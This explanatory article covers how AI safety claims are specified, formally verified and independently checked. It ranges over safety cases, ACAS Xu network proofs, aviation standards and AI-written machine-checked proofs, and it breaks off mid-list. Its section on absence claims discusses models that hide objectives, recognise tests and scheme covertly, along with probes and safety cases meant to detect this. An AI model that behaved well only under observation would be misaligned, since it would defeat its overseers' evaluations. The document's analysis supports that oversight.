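# How safety properties of AI systems are specified, verified and independently checked

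## What makes a safety claim checkable

Engineers establish that a system is safe enough to use through specification, verification and independent checking. A specification is a statement of what the system must or must not do, precise enough that any given behaviour either meets it or breaks it. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof, testing or inspection. In an independent check, people who did not build the system repeat or review that work. These practices developed around aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Efforts to extend them to artificial intelligence date back to at least 1988, when John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote a report on quality and assurance for AI software.

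The extension is far from complete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that methods for putting numerical bounds on a system's behaviour are not yet common or practical for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The statement has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries.

Suppose a hospital is buying an AI assistant that answers patients' questions from their medical records. (A real counterpart is a sepsis alarm that outside researchers tested.) The vendor says the product is safe and takes privacy seriously, which gives the hospital's staff nothing to look for. "The assistant must not disclose one patient's record to another" is more useful, because anyone can describe an event that would break it. It still leaves a good deal open, such as whether confirming that a neighbour is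 a patient counts as disclosure.

In engineering, assurance is the process of justifying a claim about a system's safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only very rarely. They want "very rarely" stated as a number, such as no more than once in a million demands. The vendor has given an assurance in the everyday sense of a promise, which it could make sincerely and keep without ever giving the hospital a reason to believe it.

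Assurance that a system is safe means little until someone has defined what unsafe behaviour would be. A metal rod for a car is rated for a certain load, temperature range and length of time. A tester can check whether the rod holds up under those conditions, and the same rod may pass for one use and fail for another. If nobody has stated how an AI system could be unsafe, no test of it can end in a pass or a fail. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, may find a hundred or none and still not know whether the model is safe for a use that nobody has defined.

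The argument is better read as one about claims, since the rod is equally strong with or without a standard, but nobody is entitled to call it safe without one. The complaint that language models have no specification is also somewhat out of date. Several developers now publish a "specification" or "constitution" for their models, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an emerging best practice. But Bengio and colleagues also find it difficult to draw a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so for much of what these models do, there is still no standard precise enough to determine whether a model has failed to meet it.

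### System, environment, property

The most exacting form of checkable claim comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the typical procedure. A verifier, usually a program, takes a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and the property that ought to hold (Φ), and outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it does not. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in a violation. Some tools also attach a certificate to a "yes", which may be hard to find but is easy to check, and whose validity implies the property. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) stresses that a proof covers all the inputs or behaviours in some large domain at once, whereas a tester trying them one by one could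 never finish.

The hospital's sentence fits this frame once somebody restates it as a rule about access. Each conversation with the assistant, or session, belongs to one logged-in patient, and each record in the database belongs to one patient. The property Φ is then:

*For every session s and every record r that the database releases to s, patient(r) = patient(s).*

Here S is the ordinary code between the AI model and the database, and E is everything that can send requests to that code, including the model. The proof does not assume that the model behaves well. Φ must hold for every request the model could possibly send, including any that a patient might trick it into making. If the verifier returns "no", the counterexample might be that a patient called Maria Silva logs in, the code looks up records by name, and the database returns the files of both Maria Silvas in the city. A programmer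 can then fix the code and run the verifier again.

A verifier's "yes" can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can always settle the question with a proof or a counterexample. Designers often give up completeness to keep soundness, commonly by using an environment model that deliberately allows more behaviours than can really occur. Any property that holds for all of those behaviours also holds for the real ones, but the verifier may raise false alarms. For example, if the model of the hospital's login server lets two patients share a session, the verifier will report a leak that could not happen on the real server, where patients never share sessions.

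Seshia and colleagues expect models of open surroundings to produce too many false alarms. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a sufficiently broad model of the traffic would yield so many spurious bug reports that nobody could use the results. One of their remedies is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than that of the learned component. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down, whereas nobody knows how to write down what a pedestrian looks like. The access rule takes the same approach, since it doesn't specify how the assistant understands a question. Seshia and colleagues also propose that designers identify the assumptions a proof depends on and have the running system monitor them, so that it can detect when the proof no longer applies.

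Even if the verifier returns "yes", the hospital still has to validate Φ, which means checking that the specification and its assumptions capture what people need in the real setting. Φ can hold while someone's medical details reach the wrong person. A patient's file may describe her sister's cancer under "family history". A clerk may have filed a letter under the wrong number, making patient(r) incorrect. The vendor may have trained the model on old records, which it could then reproduce without accessing the database. Φ also blocks some legitimate requests, such as a mother asking about her baby's vaccinations.

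*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) notes that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. Experience in aviation suggests that the danger lies in validation. The paper reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. It traces the failures that did occur to wrong or missing requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. However, the aviation industry understands its software line by line, and Bloomfield and Rushby think verification itself is difficult for systems that learn.

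### Counting leaks

The proof covers one route by which a record can escape. To learn how often information gets out by any route, the hospital can run the assistant and count the sessions in which this happens. The claim then becomes something like "fewer than one session in 1,000 discloses another patient's information". A single leak does not refute this claim, because it is about a frequency.

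If each session leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks in n sessions is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, so after n sessions without a leak, the hospital can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, a bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 sessions without a leak, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. Even at one leak per million sessions, a hospital group with 10,000 sessions a day could see a leak about every hundred days.

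Bloomfield and Rushby use a rougher rule to the same effect: after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of getting through another n hours are about even. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take a billion hours, which is about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers also understand the design in detail. If that understanding, backed by a proof or a design review, justifies 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, then n hours without a failure support a forecast of about 10n more.

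A statistical claim holds only if the test sessions are a fair sample of real use, leaks are reliably detected, and the future resembles the past. A software update can break that last condition overnight. An average over ordinary sessions also reveals little about sessions in which someone is trying to break in. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

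### What the assistant intends

Suppose the vendor also claims that the assistant does not intend to disclose anything. This is an absence claim, a claim that the system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective. Hospitals have little reason to ask for such a claim today, but governments and AI developers do, because a capable model with aims of its own might behave well only while it seemed to be under observation.

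Some safety claims are hard to check because they refer to properties, such as beliefs or values, that are hard to identify in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI system must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They observe that checking this rule would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a model, which is difficult when its workings are opaque. Bengio and colleagues add that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier systems have. In practice, most research on "alignment" therefore deals with behaviour.

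The other part concerns evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model which never had one. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If a model with a hidden objective can recognise tests and behave well during them, a clean test is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the ratio is close to one. If it is exactly one, even ten thousand more clean tests leave the odds unchanged. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them.

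The argument is weaker when the model is less able to tell a test from real use. A test that the model cannot distinguish from real use does change the probability that a safety claim is true, and so does evidence that the model is too weak to hide anything. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present, or to bound bias and robustness.

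Looking inside the model may eventually help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes caught 95 to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is a strong result for the kind of deception the researchers had set up, but weaker evidence about an objective nobody has thought to look for, because a probe has to learn from labelled examples. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that such methods are necessary for absence claims but not yet mature enough to settle them.

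### What a checker has to see

How much an outsider can confirm depends on their access. With black-box access, a checker sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, and white-box access gives the full weights (the numbers fixed by training) and activations. A checker may also see company records and talk to staff, with or without access to the model. Checking the three versions of the hospital's sentence requires quite different kinds of access.

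| Claim | Kind | What would show it false | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database never releases a record to another patient's session | Universal | One run that breaks the rule | Source code of the access layer, and the assumptions about logins and filing |
| Fewer than one session in 1,000 discloses another patient's information | Statistical | More leaks in a fair sample than the rate allows | Outputs only, from realistic use |
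| The assistant has no aim of disclosing records | Absence | Discovery of such an aim | Probably weights, activations and training history; no accepted method exists |

Seth and Sankarapu rank access on a single five-step scale taken from earlier work: behavioural, documentary, grey-box, white-box and "state-embedded". For each of 21 laws and other governance instruments, they compare the step that the accepted evidence presupposes with the step that independent testers usually reach, and they call the shortfall the audit gap. The scores are their own judgements. A single scale also fits the hospital example poorly, because checking the strongest of its three claims requires a few files of database code but not the model's weights.

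They call a safety claim *fragile* if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that cannot support the claim. Too little access can make a claim fragile, though the claim may well be true. Giving testers more access would often harm developers less than they fear. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe "double-blind" arrangements in which the tester cannot access the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the tester runs.

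### Safety cases

A hospital will want one answer about the assistant, but it has a proof, a test result and some worries about filing. Engineers combine such materials in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it.

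A safety case consists of claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence such as observations, measurements and proofs, and an argument that connects them. The argument breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. The hospital's top claim might be that, in its outpatient clinics, fewer than one session in 100,000 discloses another patient's information. The smaller claims would be that the database obeys the access rule (supported by the proof), that the model never trained on patient records (supported by the training logs), that logins identify the right person and that clerks file letters correctly. The argument also needs a claim that these cover every way a record can leak, which is hard to support and easy to forget. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might fail, such as a tablet in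 the waiting room that stays logged in.

This layout shows that the case is weakest where it relies on clerks to file letters correctly. If the hospital audits 3,000 letters and finds none misfiled, it can be 95% confident that clerks misfile fewer than one in 1,000. Unless something else limits the damage from a misfiled letter, that upper limit is a hundred times too high to support the top claim, and the proof about the database does not lower it.

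Safety cases can also degenerate into what engineers call "paper safety", where the case merely rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues see a risk of this in frontier AI, where developers tend to write the case at the end, to justify release. In established practice, engineers start the case with the first design and maintain it until the system is dismantled. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and testing is one step among many.

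Google DeepMind has published a safety case that comes close to an absence claim. It concerns "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend, but it does not address what aims DeepMind's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, might have. DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It offered test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. This is an inability argument, and it depends on strong assumptions. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework for AI developers, includes among them that further training on the test tasks reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the red team is about as good as users and the AI system at thinking of ways to cause harm.

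*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that the case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included tools and memory. They also found counterexamples to its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. For example, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, with no stealth involved. The reviewers judged DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. Bloomfield helped develop the review method, so the review is not an independent test of that method. The reviewers could find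 the weak premise because DeepMind had written it down, and they praised the case for being explicit.

### An argument or a guarantee

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting. The hazards are in the surroundings, so nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where it will run and what will surround it. They note that the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. In their account, traditional practice has eight steps: describing the environment, stating requirements, analysing hazards, writing safety requirements, validating those requirements, specifying the design, building and verifying it, and assembling the overall case. They urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI", by surrounding an opaque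 model with simpler parts that people understand. The hospital's access layer is one such part.

Advocates of guarantees distrust arguments that rest on so much judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues, who want proofs or numerical bounds relative to an explicit model of the world, compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and once engineers had a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. With a number, society can also set a limit and hold the developer to it. Barrett and colleagues' review gives this side some support, since they decided against publishing numerical weights for the evidence, partly because the estimates would have been too subjective.

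Both camps think testing alone is too weak for serious hazards, and both want numerical failure rates. They disagree about whether anyone can describe the world well enough for a guarantee to mean much. Bloomfield and Rushby call the guarantee proposals speculative and say they include only three of the eight steps that Bloomfield and Rushby list. Hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall case are missing, and they think these steps fail most often. Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least makes them explicit. Such a model can include its own chance of error. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and n at 1,000, this is about 90%.

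The formula is correct, but someone has to supply a value for ε. In the hospital, ε would include the rate at which clerks misfile letters, and the only way to learn that rate is to look through the files.

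## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Formal proof has gone furthest with neural networks that take a few numbers as input and perform one narrow task. The standard example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises a drone to turn left, turn right or carry on. ACAS Xu is the drone variant of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, which large airliners carry to warn pilots about nearby aircraft.

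The designers of ACAS Xu precomputed the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. But the networks also give answers at every point between the table's entries, and nobody has examined those answers. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those were a fair sample of real flights and all of them went well, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about two in a million encounters, but it would not show where the remaining failures lie.

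Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove that certain failures cannot occur at all.

### Five numbers in, five scores out

ACAS Xu works from seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, or intruder (ρ); the direction to the intruder (θ) and the intruder's heading (ψ), both relative to the drone's heading; the speeds of the drone (v) and the intruder (w); the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (τ); and the previous advisory. The designers allowed nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations.

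Each network therefore receives the other five numbers and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 nodes in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. One of them (property 3) is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network will not advise clear of conflict. With distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, it becomes:

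*If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.*

Here s is the score, and ψ ≥ 3.10 means that the intruder is flying almost exactly the opposite way, since a half-turn is about 3.14 radians. Property 1 covers an intruder that is at least 17 kilometres away and far slower than the drone:

*If ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v ≥ 1145 and w ≤ 60, then s(clear) ≤ 1500.*

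Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold. It does not guarantee that the network will choose that advisory, because another advisory could still have a lower score and be chosen instead.

Both properties fit the usual frame of system S, environment E and property Φ. S is the network, and Φ is the inequality after "then". E is only the list of ranges before "then" and contains no laws of motion.

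### How a verifier handles a ReLU network

Each node in these networks multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU to the total. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A node is active when its total is positive and inactive otherwise.

Once the active nodes are fixed, the network reduces to a linear function. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then quickly find an input that breaks the property or show that none exists for that combination of active nodes. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Practical verifiers depend on ruling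 out most combinations without trying them.

As a small example, suppose a two-node network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for any x between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≥ 0.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes a range of values through the network one node at a time. The first node's output lies in [0, 1]. The second node's total, x − 0.5, lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the second node's largest output from the first node's smallest gives −0.5, and subtracting its smallest from the first node's largest gives 1, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y ≥ 0. The lower bound combines the first node's output at x = 0 with the second node's output at x = 1, although both nodes always receive the same x.

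Case splitting removes this error. The second node changes state at x = 0.5, so the verifier treats the two sides separately:

- For x between 0 and 0.5, the second node is inactive, so y = x, which lies in [0, 0.5].
- For x between 0.5 and 1, both nodes are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Together the two cases give the true range, [0, 0.5], and prove the property.

Many current tools carry straight lines through the network instead of intervals, and here that makes splitting unnecessary. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the second node's output never rises above the line x/2 and never falls below the line x − 0.5. Therefore y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0, and y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The lower line could also have been the constant 0, but then the upper bound on y would have been 1, so good tools search for the slopes that give the tightest result. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and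 the true functions add up, and the verifier has to split. It then uses a procedure called branch and bound, in which it bounds each part separately, discards the parts where the property holds, and splits the rest again.

Reluplex, a 2017 program, extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, to search for an input that meets the conditions and violates the property. It temporarily allows a node's output to be inconsistent with its input. Reluplex repairs such nodes one by one, and splits a node into its two cases only after five repairs. Each split narrows the possible values of other nodes. Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split about 10% of the nodes, the rest often had only one possible state left. If any branch yields consistent values, those values are a counterexample, and if every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

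### From days to seconds

Verification was slow in 2017. Reluplex proved property 3 for 42 networks in just under eight hours. Proving property 1 for 41 networks took four and a half days and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It still did far better than general-purpose solvers. On eight easier problems with a four-hour limit for each, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per problem. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, and the solver Z3 solved none.

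Two of the properties were false, for different reasons. Under property 8, if a drone's last advisory was weak left and it has plenty of time before it loses vertical separation, the network should either repeat weak left or advise clear of conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The lookup table gave different advice there, so this was a fault in the network, and the team planned to retrain it.

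Property 2 requires that when an intruder is distant and slow, the "clear of conflict" advisory never gets the worst score. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Katz and colleagues reported that the violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, but this was a judgement about how drones should behave, which no verifier could have made, and the engineers made it after seeing the specification fail.

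Verifying ACAS Xu has since become routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed when the organisers ran them on the same set of problems. Applying each of the ten properties to the networks it concerns gives 186 ACAS Xu problems, and each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. They often needed only a few seconds per problem, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on the cases of property 1 that it could prove. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since the leading tools run on graphics processors.

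The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how far such methods now reach:

| Network's task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
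| Photo classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photo classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the winning tool failed on them far more often, partly because their attention mechanism uses more complicated functions than ReLU. The percentages also don't fairly measure how easy networks are to verify in general, because the people who propose benchmarks want to tell good tools from bad ones. For the transformers and TinyImageNet, they removed the problems that a basic method could already prove.

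Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

### What the proofs leave out

The network could satisfy property 3 and the drone could still hit the intruder, even though this property sounds the most like "the drones will not collide". It applies when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone about 20 feet to the side. Advice that might have prevented the collision had to come much earlier.

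A proof that collisions do not happen would have to cover the whole encounter. The network gives an advisory, the remote pilot or autopilot responds after a delay, the drone turns, and the intruder may turn too. Imperfect sensors then supply new inputs, possibly to a different one of the 45 networks, because τ and the previous advisory have changed. Katz and colleagues left this for future work and suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of an ACAS X lookup table, aimed at finding regions where collisions cannot occur. Researchers can now use certificates to cover every state of small control loops, and the 2026 competition included some loops with up to six state variables.

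The proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) − 0.3 comes out as about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and 0.1 + (0.2 − 0.3) as about half that, although both should be zero. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines that add numbers in different orders, which can change the advisory the network selects when two scores are nearly equal. The verifier rounds too, so it may compute a bound as just above zero when the true value is just below, and then report a false property as proved.

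Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when it exceeded one in a million. They wrote that this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Nine years later, Ladner and colleagues still had to specify the exact version of the software that evaluates counterexamples, because a borderline counterexample may be accepted on one system and rejected on another. A sensible precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example that s(clear) is above the lowest score by at least 0.01. Rounding errors then do no harm, provided someone has shown that they are smaller than this margin.

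Verifiers also have bugs, and they belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to be valid. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples. One newcomer did so 955 times, which its developer blamed largely on a last-minute bug.

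A false proof is also much harder to catch than a false alarm. A tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that anyone can run through the network, but a tool that reports that a property holds usually supplies nothing to run. The organisers will notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound. It still got credit for "verifying" 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties because those answers were correct.

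There is a similar doubt about the vision transformer results. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but a tool that answered "holds" every time would have got the same score, because the designers had removed nearly all the problems for which they could find a counterexample.

All these difficulties arise after someone has specified a property to prove, which can itself be hard. "Directly ahead" is easy to write as a range of angles, but a camera-based landing system would need a definition of "is a runway", which is no easier to write as a formula than what a pedestrian looks like.

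Researchers mostly prove local robustness instead. They take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than, say, 1/255 of the brightness range. This covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look the same to a human. One set of problems in the competition concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Even such modest claims often can't be proved. One network trained for robustness labelled 84% of 10,000 small test photographs correctly, but at a tolerance of 2/255, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both right and stable for only 66%.

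To verify a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the image the camera would see, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the scene. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems about it. The proofs cover every image the second network can generate, but they do not cover a wet taxiway at dusk if it cannot generate one. The second network therefore serves as the environment model, and somebody has to validate it.

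### Who has to accept the proof

An aviation authority decides whether evidence of this kind is enough, and it asks for more when a failure would do more harm. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that American and European authorities accept, engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed, and this determines its level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as a crash that kills most people on board. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and someone independent of the developers must check some of them. Level D software has to meet 26, and level E software has none.

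Many of these objectives concern how requirements become code. Engineers break each system requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can implement them, and reviewers trace every piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Reviewers can't trace a neural network's weights this way, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), likewise says that engineers may struggle to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

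The testing rules also suit neural networks poorly. At level A, tests must exercise every statement in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The code that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and comparisons, and a few inputs will exercise nearly all of it. A network that steered drones into each other would meet these requirements as easily as a safe one, because both can run on the same code and differ only in their weights.

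ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because its lookup table specifies what the networks should do in each stored situation. Proofs of properties 1 to 10 would give an authority firmer evidence than test results, but these ten properties leave most of the networks' behaviour unspecified.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is developing a replacement, according to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyses why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI. The new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, sets out how to develop and assure aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and the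 committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE scheduled the supporting information for a year later, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

EASA is writing the rules that such a standard would help companies meet. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026, to build this general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. When EASA described its work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, the specifications were still a proposal, and its list of recent documents did not include the second proposal.

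EASA's guidance sorts AI by how much is left to the human. A network that only advised a drone's remote pilot would be level 1, one that turned the drone under human oversight would be level 2, and one that turned it with little or no human involvement would be level 3. In June 2026 the agency opened a consultation on the first version of its guidance that covers level 3. For all levels, it wants evidence about the training data and the learning process as well as the finished model, so a proof about the finished network would be only part of what an applicant has to submit.

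An authority would also have to decide whether to trust the verifier's results. EASA suggests a principle for AI-based tools that would also suit verifiers. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool must be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. A verifier that outputs only "holds" would have to be qualified, and an authority would have to examine tens of thousands of lines of fast-changing research code. If the verifier also produced a certificate that a small program could check, the authority would need to trust only that program. Some researchers have built verifiers that produce such certificates, and Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require them from every competitor.

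## Machine-checked proofs of software, written by AI

For ordinary software, programmers already have the kind of small checker that would spare an aviation authority from trusting a whole verifier. It is the core of a proof assistant, a tool that mathematicians and programmers have used for decades. Until recently, only specialists could write the proofs. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to write them. AI companies have since used their models to prove properties of widely used programs, which are conventional code rather than AI systems.

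### An untrusted author and a small checker

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, an author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the example of a small library that reads a file in pieces, and a corrected version of it shows how such a proof works. The file holds c bytes, and the library keeps a position p, which starts at 0. When a program asks for n bytes, the library copies n bytes or however many remain, whichever is fewer, and moves p forward by that amount. The theorem is that p never exceeds c, however many requests arrive. The proof has two steps:

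- At the start p = 0, so p ≤ c.
- If p ≤ c before a request, the new position is p + min(n, c − p) ≤ p + (c − p) = c.

The kernel checks both steps and the rule of induction that joins them. If the programmer had written min(n, c), which limits each request to the size of the whole file, the second step would no longer follow and the kernel would reject the proof.

The kernel checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it, so an AI's mistakes waste time and computing power but do not get a false theorem accepted. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proof scripts one of the best uses for language models.

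seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the usual benchmark for how much work such proofs take human authors. ("Kernel" here means the part of an operating system that controls the hardware.) Lim and colleagues put the effort at two person-years to build seL4 and 20 to verify it. Its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, one expert verifies about 435 lines of code a year.

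Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem by writing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this ability to everyday software in a project called OSS-Verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project starts from tests the libraries' developers had already written.

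These are fuzz tests. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Many open-source projects maintain harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs such tests continuously. Lim and colleagues describe how OSS-Verify turns a harness into a theorem:

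1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V processors. For code in C or C++, it adds checks that turn an invalid memory access or undefined behaviour into a crash.
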